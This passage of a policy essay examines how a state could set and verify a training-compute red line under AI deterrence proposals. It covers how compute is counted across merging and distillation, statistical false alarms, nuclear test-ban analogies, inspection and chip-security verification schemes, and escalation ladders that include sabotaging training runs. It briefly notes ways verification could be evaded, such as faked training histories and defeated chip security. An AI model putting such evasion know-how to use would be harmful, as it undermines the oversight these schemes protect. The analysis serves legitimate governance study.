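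Developers can also merge models by averaging their parameters. Suppose two versions share 5 × 10^25 operations of training and each then receives another 10^25 of its own. The merged model's total is 7 × 10^25. Adding the two versions' totals would give 1.2 × 10^26, which counts the shared training twice and wrongly puts the model over the threshold. By the same rule, the computation at every site in distributed training has to be added together, because the sites merge their copies at the end of each cycle and the final model depends on the work of all of them.

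A complete count requires records from the whole project, which may span several years and several companies. A government can't tell from photographs of a building which older model the developer started from.

### How existing laws count

The European Union and California both count a model's computing across stages. The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The European Commission gives its reading of the law in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under that reading, a model's life begins with the large pretraining run, and anything the developer later does to the model, or pays someone else to do, is work on the same model, not a new one, even after the model has gone on sale.

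The Commission also expects developers to estimate, before the large run starts, how much compute the model will use in total. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, the developer should keep counting throughout the model's life and give notice as soon as it can foresee exceeding the limit. In the example above, a developer that had planned all three stages from the start would have to report before finishing the first.

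This works because going over the limit is legal in Europe. A developer can still train the model, and can argue that it poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the same notice could bring an airstrike, the developer's government would have a strong reason to insist that the later stages were never part of the plan. A deterrer would do better to judge what a developer has already done, though the deterrer would then have less warning.

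The guidelines aren't binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. But developers of these models have reason to follow the guidelines, because the Commission's power to fine them was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

A different rule applies when one company modifies another's model. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission generally presumes that a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The company that made the change then counts as the provider of a new model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* adds that if the original model carried systemic risk, the new provider takes on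 all the duties for systemic-risk models.

California's SB 53 has no such fraction, so a developer that modifies an earlier model has to include all of that model's training in its count. The two approaches give different answers if three companies carry out the three stages in the example:

| Company's contribution | Share of the model's earlier compute | More than a third? | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
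| Pretraining, 6 × 10^25 | None | Original model | 6 × 10^25 |
| Further pretraining, 3 × 10^25 | 50% | Yes | 9 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2 × 10^25 | 22% | No | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The last company takes the model past 10^26, which is what matters under California's count. By the EU's fraction, its change is too small to make it the provider of a new model. (All three versions are far above the EU's own limit of 10^25, so European regulators would already be watching the original.)

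The EU's one-third fraction protects companies that make small changes. Suppose a hospital downloads a model that took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train and adds 10^20 of its own to teach it medical terms. The hospital has added about a millionth of the original compute, so it would make little sense to treat it like the original developer. But a third is a generous allowance. If three companies in turn each raised the model's total compute by 30 percent, the total would reach 2.2 times the original, and none of the three would have passed the fraction.

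A law needs a rule of this kind because it has to decide which company owes which duties. A deterrer threatens a state, so it can add up the computing that all the companies in that state used to train a model without deciding which of them is responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when a model moves between countries. If a Chinese company downloads an American model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^25, the total crosses the red line, but most of the computing took place in the country making the threat.

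MIRI's draft treaty avoids this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, which applies regardless of the model's earlier training. This suits models trained before the agreement, since outsiders may never learn their total training compute. It is unclear whether a second addition of 10^23 FLOP would count separately, so the limit should apply to the sum of all additions.

### Whether a teacher's computing should count

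Distillation is harder to fit into any of these counts. The student can be a new model that has never shared parameters with its teacher, but it may gain much of the teacher's ability with a small fraction of the computing.

Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It writes a trillion fragments of text, and a developer uses them once to train a student with 100 billion parameters. The usual formulas (two operations per parameter for each fragment to run a model, six to train one) give these totals:

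| What the count includes | Student's total |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 10^23 |
| Also the teacher's writing | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Also the teacher's own training | 2.0 × 10^26 |

The answer changes by a factor of more than 300, and only the last count is above the line.

If the same developer trained a teacher above the line, it crossed the line then, and the student's total hardly matters. The case is harder when the teacher is just below the line. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, then spends 2 × 10^25 on a student. If it had used that 2 × 10^25 to improve the teacher instead, the total would have been 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the line. It would be odd to allow the student but forbid the improved teacher if the two models were equally capable, which is a good reason to count the teacher's training toward the student's total.

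The EU guidelines seem to support the same approach. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it defines a model broadly. On a literal reading, a student model that a developer distills from its own large model is a later development of that model, and so part of the same history.

The case for counting a teacher model's computing is much weaker when the teacher belongs to someone else. A small company that trained on answers from a foreign chatbot would cross the line because of computing that another company had done, perhaps years earlier. It probably wouldn't know how much computing went into the teacher. Text from the web now contains many chatbots' answers, so under a strict rule, almost every new model could have a long list of teachers that nobody could trace.

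The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a middle course by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A threshold like this excludes hobby projects and experiments by students, and nobody has to calculate how much of the frontier model's training compute to count toward the distilled model.

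A deterrer could adopt a similar rule. It could always count the computing a teacher used to write training text for a developer, and add the teacher's own training only when the teacher came from the developer's state. This rule would leave out the training of foreign teachers. A thousand H100s could train the student in the example in about 17 days, so a red line that tried to close this gap would have to cover very small clusters. If the teacher belongs to one of the deterrer's own companies, restricting who can use it would be more practical.

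## Deciding from outside whether a commercial run has crossed

Even if two governments agree on a limit and on which operations count toward it, the deterrer still has to decide whether a particular company has exceeded the limit. It can get this fact wrong before it considers how to respond.

### The moment of crossing

A deterrer could date the crossing from any of four moments in the life of a model:

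| Moment | Who knows at the time | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The company plans a run above the limit | A few managers and engineers | Plans change |
| The running total passes the limit | The engineers who monitor the run | Nothing visible happens |
| The company tests the finished model | The company, and perhaps outside evaluators | The model already exists |
| The company releases the model | Everyone | Release may come months later, or never |

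According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, one advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate the total before training and calculate it before release. A foreign government normally has neither figure.

Even a stolen plan could mislead an outside observer. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s plans a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes 23 days at 40 percent utilization. The model is still improving on day 23, so the managers let the run continue, and it crosses the 10^26 line on day 29. Nobody at the company intended to cross it until six days earlier. Another company might plan a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but stop before 10^26 because the results are disappointing. A spy with both plans would have wrongly predicted that only the second company would cross the line.

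A model's release is easy to observe but comes too late to mark a crossing. According to 凤凰网, the internal charts Anthropic published in December 2026 included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. If a crossing counted only on release, none of the three would have counted as crossing a line by then.

A run naturally counts as crossing a limit on total compute when its total passes that limit, but the deterrer will usually learn of this afterward, if at all. A finding that the run has not crossed is also provisional, because the company can resume training later.

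A company that goes over the limit and one that stops just short are usually both trying to build a better product, and their business plans, customers and staff may look the same. A deterrer that can't measure the run well therefore can't make up for it by judging the company's intentions.

### What outsiders can find out

Most of the evidence available to a foreign government shows how much computing a company could have done, but not how it divided that computing among models.

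| Evidence | Training compute of one model | Cluster size | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | An upper limit | Good for large, known sites | None |
| Power use | An upper limit, with hints about the type of work | Good | None |
| Chip purchases and spending | A loose upper limit | Only a total across all sites | None |
| Staff | Very little | Very little | Hints |
| Publications and released models | Sometimes, after the fact | Seldom | Good, but only for released models |
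| Espionage | Possibly exact | Possibly exact | Possibly good |

Images and power records can show that a hall with 100,000 H100s ran continuously for 60 days. At 40 percent utilization, its chips performed about 2 × 10^26 operations. Those operations could have been one training run at twice the limit, three runs at about 70 percent of it, or two months of answering customers' questions, and the roof would be equally hot in each case. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think that high-level measurements such as power use might distinguish training from serving customers, but are too coarse to establish whether a company followed a rule about training. They treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to better methods.

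Chip shipments and spending are even less direct measures of the size of a single run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 AI chips called TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. If a company could link them all, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 35 hours. The analyst Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H100, that would pay for about 7 × 10^27 operations, or 70 times the limit. Yet most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 stayed below 10^26 operations.

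A stockpile of chips can also have an innocent explanation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China buying large numbers of advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The article also gives a real example of the opposite error. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that took much less money and equipment to develop than its American rivals. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. DeepSeek attributed its success partly to better algorithms, so an analyst who watched only chips and buildings could easily have missed the advance.

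A government can also watch the people who build AI models. Advanced models need large teams, and Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. From job advertisements and the movements of well-known researchers, a government can learn that a company has begun something important, but not whether a run used 9 × 10^25 operations or twice that.

A halt in publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb, and he was right. Silence is weaker evidence in AI, where companies already keep their training compute secret for commercial reasons. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that even the company's general statement about its models would hurt the company competitively,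 according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Companies disclose some information, but often late. Cotra and Denain date the acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss to February 2026, but outsiders could see it only when OpenAI published the figures in November. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies. It proposes publishing more, including how the company divides its computing.

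Espionage is the only item in the table that might produce the exact total, since a spy with access to a company's training records could read it there. But a government may be unable to share the evidence without exposing its source, so it would have trouble convincing its allies, let alone the challenger. AI Frontiers adds that a rival could plant false information to make its progress look slower than it is. The challenger may also be unable to tell whether a spy came to check on compliance or to steal the model.

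### Forty runs and twelve alarms

Inaccurate estimates do more damage when most runs are within the limit. Suppose companies in the challenger's country carry out 40 large runs in a year, 38 at half the limit and two at twice the limit. The deterrer's analysts estimate the compute of each run, and about two-thirds of their estimates lie between a third of the true figure and three times it (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is a factor of three). These numbers are illustrative, but the accuracy is reasonable. It gives a 90 percent range of about a factor of six either way, while Epoch AI's published ranges run from a factor of 3 to a factor of 31.

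The analysts raise an alarm whenever an estimate exceeds the limit. They will wrongly accuse a run at half the limit if they overestimate it by more than a factor of two, which is

ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.63 standard deviations

An overestimate that large happens about 26 percent of the time. An underestimate that large is equally common, so the analysts catch a run at twice the limit about 74 percent of the time. Over the year they can expect

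false alarms = 38 × 0.26 = about 10

correct alarms = 2 × 0.74 = about 1.5

Only about 13 percent of the alarms are correct, even though the analysts catch about three-quarters of the crossings. For every run that crosses the line, 19 do not, so even a moderate error rate produces many more false alarms than correct ones.

Better estimates help a great deal, but only once they become very good:

| Typical error | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
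|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 3 | 10 | 1.5 | 13% |
| A factor of 2 | 6 | 1.7 | 22% |
| A factor of 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 54% |
| A factor of 1.25 | 0.04 | 2 | 98% |

The deterrer could instead raise an alarm only when an estimate exceeds three times the limit. With the original error of a factor of three, it would then expect two false alarms and 0.7 correct ones. About 27 percent of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss nearly two-thirds of the crossings. An estimate would have to reach about 13 times the limit before that run was more likely than not to have crossed it.

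The total number of alarms doesn't help either. If none of the 40 runs had crossed the line, the analysts would still expect between 10 and 11 alarms, compared with 11 or 12 if two had crossed it. Chance alone would often cause a larger difference.

A run at 50 times the limit would be much easier to identify than one near it. But a red line gives companies a reason to keep their runs just below it, where mistakes are most likely. A run at 90 percent of the limit would set off a false alarm about 46 percent of the time.

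The example also assumes that analysts are as likely to guess too low as too high. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models had typically been too high. If estimates averaged twice the true figure, with the same scatter, analysts would wrongly flag half of the runs that had not crossed the line. They would raise 19 false alarms and 1.8 correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be right.

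Such a bias may arise partly because analysts assume a very capable model must have needed a lot of computing. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家. An analyst who didn't know this would overestimate Anthropic's compute and underestimate how much it could achieve within the limit. Correcting for the bias isn't simple, because an adjustment that suits Anthropic may be wrong for a Chinese company with different chips and methods.

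### How the United States misjudged Soviet nuclear tests

American analysts faced a similar problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither side ratified it until 1990, but both said they would respect the limit from 1976. Like a compute limit, 150 kilotons is a point on a continuous scale, and the Americans had to estimate Soviet yields from outside the country.

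*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, explains how they did it. Seismometers record the size of the waves from an explosion, and analysts convert this magnitude into a yield with a formula of the form

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

Analysts commonly put the uncertainty at a factor of two. A test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons would then have about a 95 percent chance of a true yield between 75 and 300 kilotons. (With the errors in the 40-run example, the 95 percent range would be more than a factor of eight either way.) If the Soviet Union had obeyed the treaty and exploded ten bombs of 140 kilotons each, about four would have appeared to break the limit.

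Random scatter wasn't the only problem, because the formula depends on the rock. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is on older, colder rock that transmits them much better, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. Seismologists' later formulas for the two sites show how much this matters:

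| Site | Formula | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield) | 5.7 |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield) | 6.1 |

An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a legal 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons. American analysts adjusted for the difference, but too little.

In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, and repeated the charge in later reports. Many seismologists disagreed. In 1986 the CIA changed its method of estimating Soviet yields, which reportedly lowered its estimates by about 20 percent. In 1988 the OTA concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

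The analysts could study a pattern because they had records of many tests by a single government. Studying a pattern could help a deterrer judge whether a country's companies generally respect a limit on training compute, but not whether a particular company has crossed it.

To help correct the estimates, the treaty required each side to give the other geological data and the exact yields of a few past explosions, but only after ratification. The United States delayed ratification partly because it doubted that it could verify the limit, so it didn't get the data that would have made verification easier.

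In 1988 the two governments got around this by each letting the other's scientists visit its test site and measure one explosion at close range. This gave both sides a known yield to compare with the seismic signal. They then agreed on permanent rules for on-site measurement, and the treaty came into force in December 1990.

Something similar might work for AI. If a Chinese company let inspectors confirm the exact compute used to train two older models, American analysts could compare the true totals with their own estimates. The company would reveal little of current value. The comparison might let analysts correct a consistent bias in their estimates, but their estimate for each new run could still have a large random error.

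### Three inspections or seven

A government that can't trust measurements taken from a distance will want to send inspectors, and must then decide how many visits are enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear testing in early 1963. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

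Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, as Daley puts it, and neither came from a scientific calculation. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they eventually agreed on did not cover underground tests.

In the example with 40 runs, the deterrer has 11 or 12 alarms to investigate. If it inspected three of them at random, it would find 0.4 of the two real crossings on average. If it inspected seven, it would find 0.9. It could do somewhat better by starting with the highest estimates, but checking every alarm would take about a dozen inspections, about ten of them at companies that had done nothing wrong.

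The challenger has reasons to resist those visits even if it has nothing to hide. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is so rare because the access that shows a state is complying may also reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit in a later crisis. An inspector who examines a company's training records to add up the operations might also learn the model's design and how the company prepares its data.

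Daley thinks AI makes this conflict worse, because better tools for analyzing records would help inspectors both detect cheating and infer secrets. If the challenger withholds more information in response, some doubt will remain, and politicians who oppose the agreement can cite that doubt to demand still more access.

In Daley's test case, which is more modest than a red line, the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, but they could go on building more capable models. Daley expects this to be possible only if neither side thinks that a small lead will become lasting dominance. A deterrer often draws a red line because it fears such dominance, so the leading state may be unwilling to accept inspections when the deterrer most needs them.

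### Needing inspections to get inspections

MAIM's supporters hope the threat of sabotage will overcome this reluctance. In the essay for MIRI, Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat is meant to secure inspections but isn't credible until the deterrer already has them.

Abecassis sees one way out, which is for the deterrer to threaten something it can already find, such as ordinary data centers or property unrelated to AI. The deterrer would then demand access, without needing to prove that anyone had trained a forbidden model. Abecassis says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. The deterrer would also have to examine anything it learned this way very carefully, since the challenger would have revealed it only under pressure.

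Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to MAIM's critics contains a response to the charge of circularity, though it doesn't name the charge. They argue that deterrence can start with what each state can do alone and develop into international verification. Intelligence services already spy on foreign AI companies without an agreement, and most of those companies have poor security. States have little reason to build a verification system until they face a serious risk of sabotage. The threat would give them that reason, and inspections would gradually replace guesswork.

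They also argue that the danger of misreading a rival would exist without MAIM, because two states racing toward superintelligence would fear each other's hidden progress whether or not either had announced a red line.

This answer breaks the circle if espionage is good enough to support the first threats. Espionage might be good enough for the line Hendrycks and Khoja prefer, since a huge fleet of AI systems doing research without people would be hard to conceal from a well-placed spy. The answer is much less convincing for a limit on total compute, where the deterrer may have to distinguish a run just above the limit from dozens just below it. It may also work better for China than for the United States. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese companies are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, partly because their government has more freedom to watch its citizens.

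Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a rival hardens its projects against attack and dismisses demands for transparency, other states will have ample evidence of its intentions. That evidence is weaker the more often innocent companies would also refuse such demands. Suppose the deterrer asks to inspect every run that set off an alarm, and the guilty always refuse. If half of the innocent companies also refuse, to protect their secrets, there will be about five innocent refusals and 1.5 guilty ones. A refusal then raises the chance that a company is guilty from 13 percent to only 23 percent.

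If only one innocent company in ten refuses, the figure rises to about 60 percent. Innocent companies have less reason to refuse inspections that reveal few secrets, so a deterrer learns more when a company refuses one.

### What verification could add

Baker and colleagues look for methods of this kind, which would let a state prove that it is complying without handing over its models. They divide the job into four checks:

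- The company really carried out the training it declared.
- That training followed the rules.
- The company's known data centers did no other large training.
- No large data centers are hidden.

A cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to evade, so the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest one. The paper proposes six largely independent methods:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
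|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of the work they do | Hackers may defeat them, and owners may have to replace old chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data that chips exchange | The best versions need redesigned networking equipment |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and other signals, which inspectors compare with the declared work | Small violations fall within the margin of error |
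| Whistleblower programs | Employees can report violations safely | They may be loyal or afraid |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Its effectiveness is uncertain, and others can't easily check the findings |

The physical sensors come closest to showing whether a run has crossed the line. The company first declares its training runs and provides the code, data and saved copies of each model. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen segments of the training on a small cluster that both sides have secured. If the company says a certain batch of data turned one saved copy into the next, the inspectors should get nearly the same result. They also need other tests, because a company might be able to fake a convincing training history.

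The inspectors then compare the declared work with how hard the chips actually ran:

unexplained operations = operations estimated from the sensors − operations in the verified declarations

A large remainder means the company did something it didn't report. Only a small amount of information, such as a yes or no, would leave the secured cluster. The company could supervise everything that left, while the inspectors supplied and controlled the machines inside.

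Signed records from the chips could be more precise, because inspectors wouldn't have to infer from outside what the chips were computing. But the chips' security would have to withstand a government that controls the building and possibly the factory. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module made by Intel. If owners had to replace their chips, 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

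In the paper's July 2025 assessment, most of these technical methods still needed substantial research, and a determined state could probably get around them. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner. They depend on how hard it is to keep hundreds of people quiet, so they would become less effective if AI systems took over the engineers' work.

Only national intelligence can work fully without the challenger's cooperation. The other methods can improve a deterrer's estimates once the challenger has accepted some access, but they can't supply the evidence for the threat meant to win that access. A joint trial at one data center in each country, like the nuclear experiment of 1988, might be easier to agree on than a complete system.

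Access would also let the deterrer check its alarms without accusing anyone. When a finding is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose requesting clarification first, then conducting a focused investigation, and only then demanding more intrusive checks. With about ten innocent companies among a dozen suspects, most cases should end at the first or second step.

Even good accounting can miss a forbidden run at a very large company. Suppose the error of about 6 percent that Larsen and Dean consider achievable applied to a company's total computing. A company with 81,000 H100s can perform about 10^27 operations a year, and 6 percent of that is 6 × 10^25, which is below the limit. At a site the size of Colossus 2, 6 percent is about 8 × 10^26, enough for eight runs at the limit. To rule out one hidden run there, the auditors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the computing.

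## Stating the line and answering a small breach

A deterrer that has chosen a limit must decide how precisely to state it and what to do if a rival slightly exceeds it. A precise limit makes a small breach obvious, so the deterrer must either respond or visibly let it pass.

### The case for a vague line

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM's critics ask for too much precision, because deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks, like an exact line, can make a rival see a risk. Their main example is deterring cyberattacks. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

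Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that most areas of law rely on words such as "reasonable," and people still adjust their behavior to comply. They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, unusually fragile, presumably because exact rules lead people to look for gaps.

They would start with a vague line and let governments clarify it in talks. If the talks failed, they expect that a rival would learn from early, limited escalation that it had gone too far.

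To deter the theft or sabotage of American AI, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a detailed, largely classified policy and a short public statement that is "deliberately less specific." Officials would then know in advance how to respond, without telling rivals how much they could get away with.

### Does the cyber comparison hold?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list a clear red line first among the things that made nuclear deterrence work. Everyone knows what a nuclear attack is, but they see nothing as unmistakable in AI development. In MIRI's essay, Abecassis also says that deterrence needs a line the deterrer can communicate clearly and monitor, and he calls the lack of one MAIM's major problem.

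The cyber example doesn't answer them, because attacking a power grid is a hostile act that no government needs to commit in peacetime. A government unsure where the American line lies can stay far from it and lose nothing. An AI company can't stay far below a vague limit on training without giving up products and revenue, and its competitors may train closer to the limit. Wildeford and Delaney add that governments now see AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable.

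The cyber record is also less reassuring than the lack of blackouts suggests. In 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had gained lasting access to networks in energy, water and other sectors. The hackers had not carried out the forbidden attack, but they were apparently preparing to disrupt those networks in a conflict.

Wildeford and Delaney use the same nuclear threat to make the opposite point. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China enforced its own red line by hacking an American data center, it would have to guess whether Washington would consider the attack damaging enough for a nuclear response. The vague American line makes China's threat more dangerous to carry out and therefore less credible.

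The comparison with law is incomplete because a deterrer would be judging its own case. In law, a court decides what was "reasonable," and people can study its earlier decisions, but there are no earlier decisions about AI to study.

Escalation can serve as a message only if the challenger notices it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) observe in *Superintelligence Strategy* that training runs are hard to predict even without sabotage, which helps to conceal an attack. But engineers whose run fails for no obvious reason will look for a bug, and are unlikely to conclude that a foreign government sabotaged the run because it thinks their model is too large.

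A state can specify exactly what it forbids while staying vague about how it would respond. American policy on Taiwan works roughly this way. For AI, the companies and their government need to know the limit to stay within it, but not how the other state would respond if they crossed it.

### A rival that walks up to the line

The usual objection to an exact line is that a rival will go right up to it and call that compliance.

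Miller and Brewer chose 90 percent as the line for Iran. Iran was already enriching uranium to 60 percent, so the line allowed little that Iran wasn't already doing. This suggests that an exact line concedes more when the challenger is still far below it and would otherwise have stayed there.

A deterrer can also set the line low enough that it could tolerate anything just below it. If it thinks danger begins at 10^26, it could forbid training above 5 × 10^25. But if algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, a safety factor of two lasts less than five months. A larger factor lasts longer but restricts more harmless work.

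Announcing one limit and enforcing a looser one would help only for a while. If the deterrer forbids 10^26 but responds only when its estimate is above 3 × 10^26, companies will eventually notice, much as drivers learn how far above the speed limit the police will let them go.

Changes to an exact line are also easy to notice. The American Interest's *Why Red Lines Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* (2012) argues that constantly shifting lines had damaged the credibility of the governments that set them, with both Iran and the Gulf states. This is another reason to publish in advance the schedule for lowering a compute limit.

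### What happened after Syria crossed the line

In August 2012 President Obama warned Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, that the red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized," as quoted by History News Network. The warning was vague about both the act and the response. Obama said only that crossing the line would change his "calculus."

The United States responded only weakly when Syria first used chemical weapons after the warning. In August 2013, a sarin attack killed 1,400 people in a Damascus suburb, according to *The President Blinked* (Taddonio, 2015). Obama prepared airstrikes but decided to first ask Congress, which never held a full vote. Instead, Russia and the United States arranged for Syria to give up its chemical weapons.

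People still disagree about how inaction in Syria affected American credibility. Ten years later, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft (2023) argued that no ally had lost faith in American promises and no adversary had discounted real American commitments. It rejected the claim that the inaction had encouraged Russia to invade Ukraine in 2014. An older study by the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), supports this view. It found that in crises before the First World War, backing down did not usually lead adversaries to expect a country to back down again.

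Harvey and Mitton (2015), in *Fighting for Credibility*, disagree. They studied American conflicts with weaker opponents from the Gulf War to Syria, and concluded that reputations matter and sometimes carry over from one crisis to another. None of this research settles how China would react if the United States ignored a breach of a line on AI.

Governments often try to make a threat believable by making it embarrassing to abandon. The Monkey Cage's *Threats and Credibility* (2013) points out that Assad should have seen from the outset how much backing down would hurt Obama, yet ignored the warnings. In the wider research behind the article, the harm a leader would suffer from backing down was a poor predictor of whether a threat worked. A president who publicly stakes American prestige on a line at 10^26 FLOP may therefore gain less than expected, and will find it harder to correct a badly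 chosen number.

The threat did not deter Assad, but it partly succeeded in compelling him after the attack. According to The Washington Institute, administration officials credited it with leading Assad to ship out much of the stockpile, although the institute's own verdict was "questionable results at significant cost." Investigators later blamed Assad's government for another sarin attack, in April 2017.

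Stephen Biddle (2013), a defense scholar, told Congress that the United States should never have made a threat it had no interest in enforcing. He thought backing down would do harm but was still the least bad choice. He also doubted that limited airstrikes would save American credibility if they left Assad in power and the war unresolved.

### Why a small excess can't justify a strike

A deterrer can judge how serious a breach is by asking how long the rival would have had to wait to get the same model legally:

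waiting time in years = ln(total used ÷ limit) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

| Total used | Wait if efficiency triples each year | Wait if it rises sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% over the limit | 16 days | 10 days |
| 50% over | 4.4 months | 2.7 months |
| Twice the limit | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| Ten times the limit | 25 months | 15 months |

A company that exceeds the computing limit by 5 percent gains about as much as it would from two weeks of progress in algorithms. Nobody would believe a threat to bomb a data center over a breach that small.

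The evidence will often be weak too. A response is worthwhile only if

chance that the breach is real × loss prevented > cost of responding

In the earlier example with 40 training runs, only 13 percent of the alarms were correct. Suppose a strike means a loss of 30 for the deterrer, as in the model of small steps. To be worthwhile, it would have to prevent a loss of about 230 whenever the alarm was correct, but the rival's whole project would do only 100 worth of harm. A response that means a loss of 1, such as a formal demand for an explanation, would have to prevent a loss of only about 8.

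Governments faced a real breach of this size in 2019. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 percent. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in July 2019 Iran began enriching to about 4.5 percent. By the formula for separative work, each kilogram at the new level had already received about 69 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, up from 64 percent at the old limit.

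*Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* (Brewer and Nephew, 2019) describes how John Bolton, the national security adviser, linked any expansion of enrichment to a deliberate attempt to shorten Iran's breakout time. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy saw Iran's breaches as mainly political signals. If Iran had rushed to build a bomb, inspectors could have reported it within days, and Iran had not threatened to reduce their access. The center advised Washington to prioritize that access over "arbitrary breakout timelines."

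### The escalation ladder

MAIM's answer is a ladder of responses, so that a deterrer can start with something milder than a missile. Hendrycks and colleagues give examples for each rung:

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, bugging their devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, degrading a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centers or power plants |
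| Physical attack | Strikes on a data center or its power plant |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

According to MIRI, a ladder gives the challenger a chance to back down and lets the deterrer show its determination gradually, so that the challenger may come to believe the higher threats.

But the ladder ranks responses without matching them to breaches. It also includes few useful responses to a breach of 5 percent. States spy on one another's AI companies anyway, so espionage will not look like a penalty, and the next rung is already sabotage. The ladder has no rung for a warning, a demand for records or a trade restriction.

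The middle rungs may not last either. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect AI projects to become harder to hack, partly because AI systems will find and fix their own weaknesses. If sabotage stopped working, the deterring state would have only missiles left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think enforcement may have to react to quite small deviations, because a state could gain so much by cheating. They know of few concrete proposals for doing this and no reliable way to find the right amount of pressure.

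A rival might also see the rungs in a different order. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) leaves open how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be, because that depends partly on how much the rival's armed forces rely on the infrastructure. An attack meant to disable one training run might also shut down a system that an army was using.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, supplies the missing steps short of force. A government that suspects a breach notifies the other side, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the treaty's council can order more monitoring, require a state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Force is a last resort except in emergencies. A state that uses it must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop,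 as soon as security permits.

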